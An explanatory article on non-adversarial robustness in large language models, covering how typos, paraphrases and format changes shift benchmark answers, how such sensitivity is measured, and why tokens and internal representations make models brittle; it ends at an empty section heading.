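# Non-adversarial robustness in large language models, and whether harmless input variation can make them more reliable

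## What is non-adversarial robustness?

A large language model is a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce new text. Non-adversarial robustness is how well such a model keeps giving correct answers when its input varies as it does in ordinary use, such as when a user rewords a question, a developer changes the layout of the input, or somebody mistypes a word. Adversarial robustness, which is better known, concerns inputs that someone has chosen to make the model fail. Models change their answers under ordinary variation often enough to make a single test score misleading. Several research groups have also tried to use this variation to make models more reliable, for instance by asking a question in several wordings and taking the most common answer.

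Suppose that someone asks a model for the capital of Australia in four ways:

| Version | Input | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | What is the capital of Australia? | Canberra |
| Paraphrase | Which city is Australia's capital? | Canberra |
| Format change | WHAT IS THE CAPITAL OF AUSTRALIA? | Canberra |
| Typo | What is the captial of Australia? | Sydney |

The preceding example is invented, but real ones are similar. In *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 Chat (13B) a passage about differentiable functions and asked whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. The correct answer is no. The model answered yes to the original question, which was all in lower case, and to two paraphrases. It correctly answered no when the question was all in capitals, and when it began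 with a capital letter but had no question mark. When the question had both the initial capital and the question mark, the model answered yes again. A harmless change can therefore correct a wrong answer as well as cause one. Across the models and datasets in the study, accuracy was slightly lower on average for the changed versions, but individual answers changed in both directions.

The prompt is all the text the model receives, including instructions, any background passage, and the question. Software splits it into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. A typo or an extra space can therefore produce quite a different token sequence, even if a reader hardly notices it. To write a reply, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The sampling temperature controls how random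 this choice is. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, and raising the temperature gives less probable tokens a better chance.

A version of an input is any form of it, including the original, which is called the clean input. A perturbation is a change that turns the clean input into another version. A paraphrase changes the words or sentence structure but keeps the meaning. A format change affects only layout, such as spacing, letter case, separators or the labels on answer options. Character noise introduces misspellings. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions researchers use to compare models, usually insert every question into one fixed prompt template, so changing the template affects every question.

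### When is a variation benign?

A benign variation is a change to the input that nobody designed to cause an error and that preserves both the correct answer and the information needed to reach it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) similarly requires that the expected answer stay the same and that no information necessary for it be lost. This criterion concerns only the task, so a version can be clumsier than the original, or be split into entirely different tokens by a model, and still count as equivalent. When Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues applied typos, stray spaces, rewordings and similar changes to well-known benchmarks, average accuracy fell by as much as 21%.

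Researchers have to check whether actual perturbations meet the criterion. Romanou and colleagues checked the four changes most likely to violate it: typos, deletion of small function words, merged words and split words. For each change, they gave GPT-5 100 pairs of original and perturbed questions from each of six benchmarks, 2,400 pairs in all, and asked whether the change had altered or removed crucial information. GPT-5 flagged five pairs, about 0.2% of the total. All five involved words or symbols with a logical or quantitative function. Splitting "greater than" can change the logic of a question, and deleting "of" may make a relation between two quantities ambiguous.

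Three expert annotators also labelled 35 pairs for each combination of change and benchmark. They agreed with one another in 89% of cases, and the GPT-5 judge agreed with them in 94%. If their sample resembled the judge's, the annotators must have objected to roughly 6% of the pairs, because the judge passed 99.8%. The true rate of preservation may therefore be somewhat lower than 99.8%, which matters because many of the accuracy losses under study are only a few percentage points.

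GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the annotators rated their quality on a five-point scale. About 98% of the ratings were a 4 or a 5. A faithful paraphrase can still be easier than the original. Romanou and colleagues point out that a language model may standardise the wording when it rewrites a question, or produce the sort of text that language models handle best. A paraphrase can also add a hint. For example, "Which gas giant is the largest planet in the solar system?" keeps all the information in "Which is the largest planet in the solar system?" and has the same answer, Jupiter, but it reduces the candidates from eight to at most four. This version passes the *Brittlebench* criterion as worded, but it is not benign in the stricter sense, because answering it takes less knowledge.

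When a question is ambiguous, a model can give conflicting answers to two wordings of it and be right both times. "Who won the World Cup in 2023?" has at least three defensible answers (Spain in women's football, Australia in men's cricket, South Africa in men's rugby), and a small change of wording may change which tournament the model takes it to mean. The same problem arises in *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade text, which pairs each item with two differently worded instructions. The benchmark assumes that phrases such as "factually correct" and "accurate" mean the same to the model. If they do not, a model that follows both instructions correctly looks unstable. An automatic audit confirmed that both wordings in a pair allow the same set of answers and that neither inverts the question, but such an audit cannot show that the two wordings set the same threshold for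 a "yes".

A small edit is not a benign variation, by the definition above, if it changes the correct answer. For example, psychologists test whether a person understands false beliefs with a story in which a character cannot see what a container holds. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a framework for psychological research on language models, lists switching the container from opaque to transparent among the "seemingly trivial" alterations that make models fail. But a character who can see the contents has no reason to be wrong about them, so this edit changes the correct answer.

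### Expected correctness and worst-case correctness

The formal difference between the two kinds of robustness is older than current language models. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set it out for image classifiers, where the ordinary changes are things like snow, blur and poor contrast. It carries over to text without much difficulty. Take one question and a set of versions of it. Let P(v) be the probability that version v turns up in use, and let c(v) be 1 if the model answers v correctly and 0 if it does not. Then:

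- Non-adversarial robustness is the sum of P(v) · c(v) over all versions, which is the expected correctness.
- Adversarial robustness is the minimum of c(v) over all versions that an opponent can find, which is the correctness on the worst one.

An average over many questions turns either quantity into a score for the model. (Hendrycks and Dietterich write the worst case with one distortion for the whole test set. Letting the opponent choose afresh for each question, as here, is at least as harsh.)

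Suppose a question has 20 equally likely versions and the model answers 19 of them correctly. Its non-adversarial robustness on that question is 19/20 = 0.95. If an opponent can find the version it gets wrong, its adversarial robustness is 0.

The gap between expected and worst-case correctness depends on how the errors are spread across questions. Suppose a test has 100 questions with 20 versions each. Model A fails exactly one version of every question. Model B answers 95 questions correctly in every version and gets the other five wrong in every version. Both have an expected correctness of 0.95, but worst-case correctness is 0 for A and 0.95 for B. B lacks the ability to answer its five failed questions, so rewording them won't help. Choosing a better wording, or taking a vote over several wordings, could in principle remove all of A's errors.

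In practice, someone also has to decide what c(v) is, and careless grading can make a stable model look unstable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and found that much of the apparent sensitivity came from the scoring, for example from rigid matching rules that reject a correct answer if it is worded unexpectedly. When a language model graded the answers instead, the variance between templates fell substantially.

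A good expected score is no evidence of a good worst-case score. For image networks, *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network can withstand random noise and remain vulnerable to attack. If each attempt independently produces an error with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 0.05, that is 5% after one attempt, 64% after 20 and over 99% after 100, so a low average failure rate gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. Heavy ordinary use has a similar effect. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that behaviour too rare to appear in a small test can surface once a model handles billions of requests.

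Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each query in a small set of varied user requests, and then reviewed and revised them by hand. A judging model estimated how often the tested model's reply would beat one from a version of GPT-4. The worst-prompt score takes, for each query, the lowest result among the eleven versions. For Llama-2-70B-chat the results were:

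| Which version counts | Win rate against GPT-4 |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 32.2% |
| Average of all eleven | 29.2% |
| Best of eleven | 54.9% |
| Worst of eleven | 9.4% |

These paraphrases are benign because nobody wrote them to make the model fail, but taking the minimum score is an adversarial way of measuring performance. The minimum also depends on the number of paraphrases, since a twelfth could lower it but never raise it. An opponent free to choose any wording would therefore push the score to 9.4% or below. If the replies or the judge's marks fluctuate, some of the gap between the minimum and the mean would probably appear even with eleven copies of the same wording, because the lowest of eleven noisy measurements falls below their mean.

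A milder standard is to require correct answers on most versions. Robey and colleagues (2022) proposed this for image classifiers in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, as a compromise between judging models on the average case and on the worst case, which they considered overly conservative. If the requirement were 90% of versions, a model that answered 19 out of 20 correctly would pass.

### The adversarial label depends on how someone chose the change

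A typo looks the same whether it is accidental or deliberate, and researchers have not always distinguished the two. In *PromptRobust*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested models with misspellings, synonyms, irrelevant added sentences and prompts translated from other languages. They called all of these "adversarial prompts", which they admitted was "a slight abuse of terminology", although they wanted to imitate ordinary users' mistakes. In their human study, at least 85% of the subjects found the prompts acceptable.

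Their method, however, is adversarial in the formal sense. It defines the perturbation as the permitted change to the prompt that maximises the model's total error over a set of examples. Searching for one such prompt took about 100 passes through the dataset on average. Romanou and colleagues add typos at random, with a fixed probability for each word. The same misspelling could appear in both experiments, but only the search would select it for the damage it did. Accuracy losses after a search will therefore usually overstate the effect of typos for the average user.

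The field lacks standard definitions of robustness, as Kumar and Mishra (2025) complain in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*. They list resistance to attacks, sensitivity to prompt wording and tolerance of noisy input as separate dimensions. The last two cover most benign variation. In *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026) use "non-adversarial" for random changes that are neutral in meaning, and derive robustness certificates, which are proved bounds on the effect of such changes.

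### Change of domain, and chance

Kumar and Mishra's list also includes performance on data unlike the training data. A model that answers questions about news articles well but questions about medical notes badly is affected by a change of domain. These are different questions with different answers, so there is no clean input to compare them with. The two categories can overlap, since heavily misspelt text may itself be rare in the training data, but a benign variation always has an original with the same correct answer.

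Chance is harder to separate out. At a temperature above 0, a model may give two different answers to exactly the same prompt, and an experimenter who tries each wording once cannot tell whether the wording or the draw changed the result. Romanou and colleagues split the total variance of correctness into three parts:

total variance = variance between questions + variance between versions of a question + variance between runs of one version

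The first part reflects how hard the questions are for the model, the second reflects its prompt sensitivity, and the third reflects chance. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they cannot separate prompt sensitivity from chance, and they treat their figure for prompt sensitivity as an upper bound.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency and prompt robustness separately. They study agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps with software tools, and don't consider attacks. To measure consistency, they repeat the same task under identical conditions. If the agent succeeds in a share p of the runs, its score on that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. To measure prompt robustness, they reword the instructions, for example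 from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", and divide accuracy on the rewordings by accuracy on the originals, capping the result at 1.

### Two senses of "reliable"

A model can be more reliable because it is more often correct, or because it is more stable, meaning that it gives the same answer to every version of a question. A model that answered "Sydney" to all four versions of the question about Australia would be perfectly stable, even though the answer is wrong. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure stability separately, as the probability that a model gives the same answer to a perturbed input as to the clean one, whether or not that answer is correct. The corresponding idea in psychology is parallel-forms reliability, which means that two equivalent forms of a test should give the same result. *From Prompts to Constructs* applies that standard to language models. *Prompt Robustness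 Is Task-Dependent* (2026) compares objective questions with questions of belief or opinion. For questions of belief or opinion, only stability can be measured, because there is no correct answer.

A more stable model can be less accurate. On a set of factual questions, Ackerman and colleagues found that Flan-T5-XXL was right 13% of the time on both the original and the changed wordings. Llama 3 Instruct (70B) fell from 37% to 33%, and its results on individual questions moved more in both directions, but it was still right about two and a half times as often as Flan-T5-XXL on the changed wordings. A model's average can also stay the same while its individual results change. If an agent fails ten tasks after a rewording that it used to complete, and completes ten others that it used to fail, it gets a perfect 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of prompt robustness, although twenty of its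 results have changed.

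## How much do harmless input changes alter answers?

The highest published figures come from format changes. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) varied features such as letter case, spacing and separators, and found that a model's accuracy on one task could differ by as much as 76 percentage points between two formats. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) paraphrased the instructions instead. Across 6.5 million test instances, it found that a paraphrase could change which model scored higher. Both results made it hard to trust a benchmark score from a single prompt template. But 76 points is a maximum over many tasks and formats, and most effects in later studies are far smaller.

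Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed less still. Many prompts begin with a few solved examples that show the model what kind of answer to give. (Researchers call these prompts few-shot, and prompts without examples zero-shot.) Su and colleagues kept the examples and the question fixed and changed only the character between one example and the next, trying 30 characters in all. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects, they got these accuracies:

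| Model | Best separator | Worst separator | Spread (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.99% (newline) | 33.68% (&) | 18.31 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.02% (!) | 41.53% (#) | 23.49 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.16% (!) | 30.79% (?) | 29.37 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.23% (!) | 64.18% (closing bracket) | 16.05 |
| GPT-4o | 78.59% (@) | 32.97% (?) | 45.63 |

They could make any of the models they ranked come first by choosing the separator. GPT-4o averaged 69.30% over all 30 separators, with a standard deviation of 8.80 points, but more than half of the variance came from the question mark, which few people would use to separate examples. The spread was smaller on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, where the four open models varied by 1.8 to 10.5 points.

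Su and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by adding a line to the prompt to tell the model which character separated the examples. This raised Llama 3.1 70B's average on a test of common-sense questions from 52.2% to 77.8%, so the model could evidently answer many of the questions it had been getting wrong. Gains elsewhere were often much smaller, with the smallest at 1.5 points.

### The Brittlebench results

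Romanou and colleagues ran a broader test, with more kinds of change and two commercial models. They used six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC, GPQA (graduate-level science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA and LogiQA. The models were Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The perturbations fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes: typos, missing function words, extra spaces, split words and merged words.
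- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or newlines at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation: an added persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing: new words, new sentence structure, or free rewording.

The table gives the largest drop in each group, in percentage points, for zero-shot prompts:

| Model | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
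| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | none |

Romanou and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over the six benchmarks for each perturbation, and the table shows only the largest drop in each group. Claude's average fell from 78.64% on the clean questions to 72.15% with runs of extra spaces, a drop of 6.49 points. Its mean drop over all six word-level changes was 3.2 points, and GPT-5's was 5.5. "None" means that every kind of paraphrase raised the average. The two Llama 3.1 models gained between 1.8 and 3.2 points from paraphrases. Claude also did slightly better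 with spaces or newlines at the ends of the prompt.

The word-level changes were severe, and hardly anyone writes with so many errors. Under the default settings, each word has a 50% chance of a typo, and each character has a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten extra spaces. When Romanou and colleagues varied the number of typos for two of the larger open models, accuracy fell more or less steadily as the typos increased, so a user who mistypes one word in twenty should see a much smaller drop in accuracy than the one in the table.

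GPT-5 looks less robust than Claude, but six benchmarks are too few to be sure. Romanou and colleagues resampled the benchmarks to see how much the results depend on which ones were included. The 95% interval for the word-level drop runs from 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude and from 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5. For paraphrasing, GPT-5's interval is 0.7 to 12.4. GPT-5 also ran with minimal internal reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it can do. Both models date from 2025, and their results may not apply to newer models or to agents, which carry out many steps in a row.

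Padding lowered the scores of the smaller open models most. Quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score from 43.48% to 21.87%. Combining perturbations caused even larger drops. Certain pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's MMLU score by up to 45 points, and the size of the drop depended on which perturbation came first.

Results were more erratic on tests where the model writes out a full solution. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 37.20% to 0.92%, largely because models copied the damaged spelling into their code. A program containing "numbe r" instead of "number" won't run, even if its logic is right. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, padding lowered the same model's score from 65.05% to 20.47%, while augmentation raised Llama 3.3 70B's from 53.75% to 65.58%.

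Step-by-step reasoning gave little protection. Romanou and colleagues tested Claude with and without it under three word-level changes: typos, missing function words and extra spaces. Without reasoning, mean accuracy fell 2.79 points, from 92.00% to 89.21%. With reasoning, it fell 2.38 points, from 93.02% to 90.64%, so reasoning removed about a seventh of the loss. GPT-5, acting as a judge, rated the reasoning two to three points lower out of 100 on the altered questions, so the changes may have damaged the reasoning itself.

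A single perturbation changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. However, one swap between neighbours is enough to count as a change, and some neighbours had similar scores on clean inputs. Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had clean averages of 66.41% and 64.67%. The correlation between the old and new rankings is more informative because it measures how much the order changed. It is 1 if the order stays the same, and 0.94 if two neighbours among six models trade places. With spaces around punctuation, it averaged 0.91, so the typical change was little more than one such swap. With newlines at the ends of the prompt, it averaged 0.63, which indicates a much larger reordering.

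### What share of the variation comes from the version?

From the variance between questions and between versions, Romanou and colleagues calculate a brittleness score for each model. Suppose a test has two questions with four versions each, and score a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

| Question | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
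| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Six of the eight answers are correct, so the overall mean is 0.75 and the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. It has two parts:

- Variance between questions: the means 1 and 0.5 each lie 0.25 from the overall mean, and 0.25² = 0.0625.
- Variance between versions: this is 0 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B, which averages to 0.125.

The brittleness score is the variance due to versions divided by the total variance, here 0.125 / 0.1875, or two thirds. To score a model on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues add up each of these variances across the benchmarks before dividing. The score was about half for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. When they calculated it for each benchmark across all the models, it was over half for MMLU and GPQA, while on the other four most of the variance came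 from the questions.

A model can have a brittleness score above one half even when far fewer than half of its answers change. Suppose it answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly in every version, and the other ten correctly in half of the versions. Its accuracy is 95%. The variance between versions is 0.025 and the total variance is 0.0475, so its brittleness score is 53%. Any model whose only errors are on questions it gets right half the time scores above one half, however few of those questions there are. A strong model can therefore have a high brittleness score because it makes few other errors. The score also depends on the set of perturbations, since harsher ones would raise it for any model.

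### Gains and losses cancel out

An average drop in score understates the new errors, because corrected answers offset some of them. Attack tests don't normally show corrected answers, since the attacker keeps only the changes that do damage. The usual measure in those tests is the performance drop rate, 1 − p/o, where o is the score on the original and p is the mean score on the perturbed versions. Ackerman and colleagues point out that this rate gives a rise far more weight than an equal fall, and is undefined if the model got the original wrong and some of the perturbed versions right.

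They propose a normalised form of Cohen's h, a standard statistic for the difference between two proportions:

h = (2/π) · (arcsin √p − arcsin √o)

It runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the model did better on the perturbed versions. Some examples:

| Original (o) | Perturbed (p) | Drop rate | h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.875 | −0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | −7 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.33 |
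| 0 | 0.5 | undefined | +0.50 |

The average of h over all questions measures the net effect, and the average of its absolute value measures the total movement in both directions. For Llama 3 Instruct (70B) on factual questions, the net effect was −0.04 and the total movement was 0.15. Losses therefore came to about 0.095 and gains to about 0.055, so more than a third of the movement was improvement.

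Tran (2026) gives an even clearer case in *perturber*, a software library for generating perturbations. One perturbation, which replaces words with others that people easily confuse with them, left every model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge almost unchanged but changed around fifty of each model's answers. This is an early result from an unfinished study, and Tran does not present it as a measured rate for models in general.

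The effects of different kinds of paraphrase can also cancel out when averaged. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested five kinds: changed prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, a more formal style, and African American English. They ran nine open models of up to 12 billion parameters on parts of MMLU and on BBQ, a test of social bias. Averaged over all five kinds of paraphrase, accuracy changed by about 2% or less of its original value. But Gemma 3 12B's accuracy on abstract algebra fell by nearly 12% when the voice was switched, and its accuracy on econometrics rose by 5.56% with synonyms.

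The algebra result needs some caution because the changes are relative, so a 12% fall from an accuracy of 50% is only six points, and a single MMLU subject may have only a hundred or so questions. Some of the paraphrases were also unreliable. Chataigner and colleagues filtered them automatically and checked the filter against human judgements on one part of BBQ. Human annotators accepted only 42.6% of the voice changes that passed the filter, compared with 92.56% of the changes to formal style. Some of the apparent sensitivity to voice may therefore be a response to bad paraphrases.

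### Synonyms and sentence structure

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) examined whether changes to words or to sentence structure affect scores more. They tested 23 models on three benchmarks at temperature 0. For one set of versions, Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms. For the other, a grammar parser found sentences that allowed a particular change, such as active to passive, and Llama made the change without altering the vocabulary. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points, and structural changes lowered them by 1.64.

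The figure for synonyms is probably too high as a measure of benign variation, because the answer options changed as well. In one of the paper's examples, a question about Abraham Maslow's theory of motivation, the synonym version changes the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". "Hierarchy of needs" is the theory's name, so a student who knew the theory well might hesitate over the new option. This change isn't benign by the definition in the previous section, because it removes information that helps identify the answer. The original instructions to Llama did ask it to keep technical terms, so this may not have happened in every question.

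On MMLU, larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones, with a correlation of 0.84 between log model size and accuracy loss. Kostić and colleagues take this as evidence that size can make a model more fragile. A simpler explanation is that the smallest models had little accuracy above chance to lose. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, roughly what guessing would give, and fell by 0.9 points. All 18 models that started above 60% lost between 7.6 and 10.2 points, whatever their size. On the other two benchmarks, larger models tended to lose less.

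The ranking on MMLU hardly changed because the models' losses were so similar. Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models and is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.98 with synonyms. A perturbation can therefore lower every model's accuracy substantially without changing the ranking. The wide range of original scores, from 13.3% to 86.1% across the 23 models, also helped keep the order stable. Rankings were less stable on SQuAD (τ = 0.93), where the model has to find an answer in a passage, and on AMEGA (τ = 0.89), a test of medical advice.

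AMEGA is closer to practical use than an exam. It contains 20 patient cases written by physicians, with 135 open questions, and a language model grades the replies against clinical guidelines on a scale up to 50. Synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points, and structural changes lowered it by 0.54. The drop with synonyms was statistically significant for nine of the 23 models. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina and colleagues edited patients' messages without altering the clinical facts, using changes such as added typos or a different style. The models' treatment recommendations became inconsistent, and the errors tended towards recommending less care. A change of a few points on an exam mostly complicates comparisons between models, but here people who write less carefully may get worse advice.

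### How much of the effect comes from the scoring?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua and colleagues attribute much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring, and some of the most extreme results above do look like failures to answer in the required form. Romanou and colleagues told the models to put the letter of their answer inside a special tag, and their software read only that tag. When the prompt included solved examples and was enclosed in quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.67%. Guessing would score about 20 to 25% on questions with four or five options, so failing to understand the questions would not by itself explain such a low score. Many of the model's replies probably contained no answer that the software could read. That is still a failure for anyone whose software depends on the tag, but it isn't evidence that the model knows less about science or logic when the prompt has extra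 quotation marks.

The smaller drops are harder to explain this way. When Romanou and colleagues compared Claude with and without reasoning, they excluded every question for which they could not extract an answer, and accuracy without reasoning still fell by 2.79 points. In the main table, the same three perturbations lowered Claude's accuracy by 5.1 points on average. The exclusions may account for part of the difference, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because clean accuracy was much higher in the reasoning comparison (92.00% against 78.64%).

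SQuAD allows a more direct test, because Kostić and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways. The strictest requires an exact match with the reference answer, the next gives credit for overlapping words, and the most lenient compares meanings. Averaged over the 23 models, synonyms lowered these scores by 4.2, 3.4 and 1.8 points. Lenient scoring thus removes more than half of the loss, as Hua and colleagues would predict. But the lenient scores also start much closer to 100. Llama 3.3 70B lost 5.1 points from 82.3 on exact match and 1.9 points from 95.9 on meaning. Measured by its shortfall from a perfect score, the model looks no more stable under lenient scoring, because that shortfall grew by 29% on exact match and by 46% on meaning.

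Software can also score a model's answers without reading its reply. In Tran's examples, it picks the answer option to which the model gives the highest probability. The answers still changed when the question did, even though the options were identical in every version. Hua and colleagues object to this method as well, because the most probable option may not match what the model would write, but it does rule out rigid text matching as the cause of the changes.

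The objection probably explains a good part of the largest losses, especially in small models and under format changes. It doesn't fully explain the few points that models lose when the question itself has typos or is reworded. Grading by meaning is also imperfect, because the grader is usually another language model, which is also sensitive to how it is prompted.

### Scoring over several versions

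Adding questions, the usual way to make a benchmark more precise, doesn't correct for a bad template. Random typos affect each question separately, so their effects partly average out over a long test. But a template that lowers a model's score by eight points on 100 questions will lower it by about eight points on 10,000, and the only remedy is to use more templates.

GPT-4o's scores had a standard deviation of 8.80 points across the 30 separator characters, so a researcher who picked one at random would typically miss the overall mean by about that much. Averaging over k randomly chosen separators reduces the standard error to roughly 8.80/√k, which is 2.8 points for ten. The researcher can also report the spread, which requires more than one template. To compare two models, it makes sense to run both on the same versions and count how often each scores higher. A model that leads by two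 points on average but loses on 12 of 30 templates is a much less certain choice than one that leads on all of them.

The average also depends on which versions of a question go into it. Expected correctness weights each version by how often it occurs in use, but test sets rarely do this. Claude scored 78.64% on clean questions and 74.36% with typos in about half of the words, a plain average of 76.5%. If one user in ten made that many typos, the expected score would be 0.9 × 78.64 + 0.1 × 74.36 = 78.2%, less than half a point below the clean result. A service whose users mostly type in a hurry or in a second language would need different weights, and a different model might score best.

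Running every question in ten versions takes ten times as much compute, which Romanou and colleagues acknowledge as a drawback of their method. Giving each question one template, drawn at random from a large set, estimates the same average with no more compute than an ordinary test, but it can't show which individual answers would change with the wording.

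## Why do harmless changes alter answers?

A harmless change to the input can change the answer because it changes the tokens, from which the model computes everything else. The common word "capital" probably has its own token, while the misspelling "captial" might be split into "capt" and "ial". The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and the vectors for the two fragments may not resemble the vector for "capital". A new separator has a similar effect because it puts different tokens around the same words.

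The vectors pass through a series of layers, in each of which a mechanism called attention sets how much each position in the text draws on the others. The model multiplies its current vectors, H, by learned weights, W, to produce queries and keys, then compares these to score every pair of positions. In *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) write the perturbed vectors as H + ε. The queries then change from HW to HW + εW, and the keys change in the same way, so the scores change too. The model turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, so extra weight on a stray fragment leaves less for other words. If fine-tuning has added more learned weights to the layer, they also act on ε and can amplify the disturbance. Li and colleagues caution that attention doesn't fully explain a model's output, which also depends on the content of the vectors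 and on later processing.

The last layer produces the scores behind the next-token probabilities. If only two answers are plausible, the result depends on the margin, which is the correct answer's score minus the wrong answer's. The decision boundary is the point where the margin is 0. Suppose that a typo lowers the margin by 0.3 on two questions:

| Question | Clean margin | Probability of correct answer | Margin with typo | Probability of correct answer |
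| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 0.2 | 55.0% | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| Clear | 5.0 | 99.3% | 4.7 | 99.1% |

At temperature 0, only the answer to the close question flips. A shift of 0.3 in the other direction would correct a wrong answer whose margin was −0.2, so the same perturbation can cause some errors and remove others. In a longer reply, each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early flip can change everything after it.

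### Internal representations follow the wording

Several experiments suggest that the later layers only partly remove the differences between the vectors for versions of the same question, so those differences can still affect the answer.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, studied models that play two text-based games, one about moving around a grid and one about household tasks. They presented the same information in four formats: with line breaks, in a different order, with XML-style tags, and as ordinary prose. They compared the models' internal vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity was close to 1 for different situations in the same format, but below 0.5 for the same situation in different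 formats, so the vectors reflected the format more than the content. The models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and are now old. Two prompts in the same format also share much of their text, so some of the similarity is unsurprising.

A later comparison largely avoids the problem of shared text. Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters. They measured how similar the models' vectors were for two versions of the same example, then subtracted the similarity for versions of different examples. Both comparisons used different templates for the two versions. A result near 0 means that the model represents two wordings of a question as hardly more alike than two unrelated questions. The difference was at most 0.063, except in models trained specifically to give versions of the same example similar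 vectors, where it was 0.74 to 0.79. However, the vectors were taken at the end of the correct answer, and many of the tasks have only a few possible answers. Unrelated questions therefore often end in the same word, which would also push the difference towards 0.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters could still tell true statements from false ones when the wording became unfamiliar. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which is not a harmless variation because it reverses the correct label.

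To measure unfamiliarity, they used perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token)

Perplexity is higher for less predictable text. If a model gives every token in a statement a probability of 1/4, for example, the statement's perplexity is 4. For the OLMo models, whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often a statement's word sequences appeared in the training data.

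The study tested three ways to separate true from false statements. Two used probes, which are small classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors, and the third asked the model directly and compared the probabilities of "true" and "false". Each method was judged by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, which is 0.5 for guessing. On simple factual statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B, but AUC fell as perplexity rose. The same happened on three harder datasets, most steeply on MMLU, where it happened even with questions that the model had answered correctly in an ordinary test.

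Haller and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the altered statements, so unfamiliar text does not explain these declines. They conclude that the model's knowledge is shallow and tied to surface form. The evidence also allows a weaker conclusion, because the two probes read only the vector at the last token, and a model may hold the information elsewhere or in a form they miss. Heavy typos can also destroy some of a statement's content as they raise perplexity, so part of the decline may reflect information lost from the text.

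### No template is best for every question

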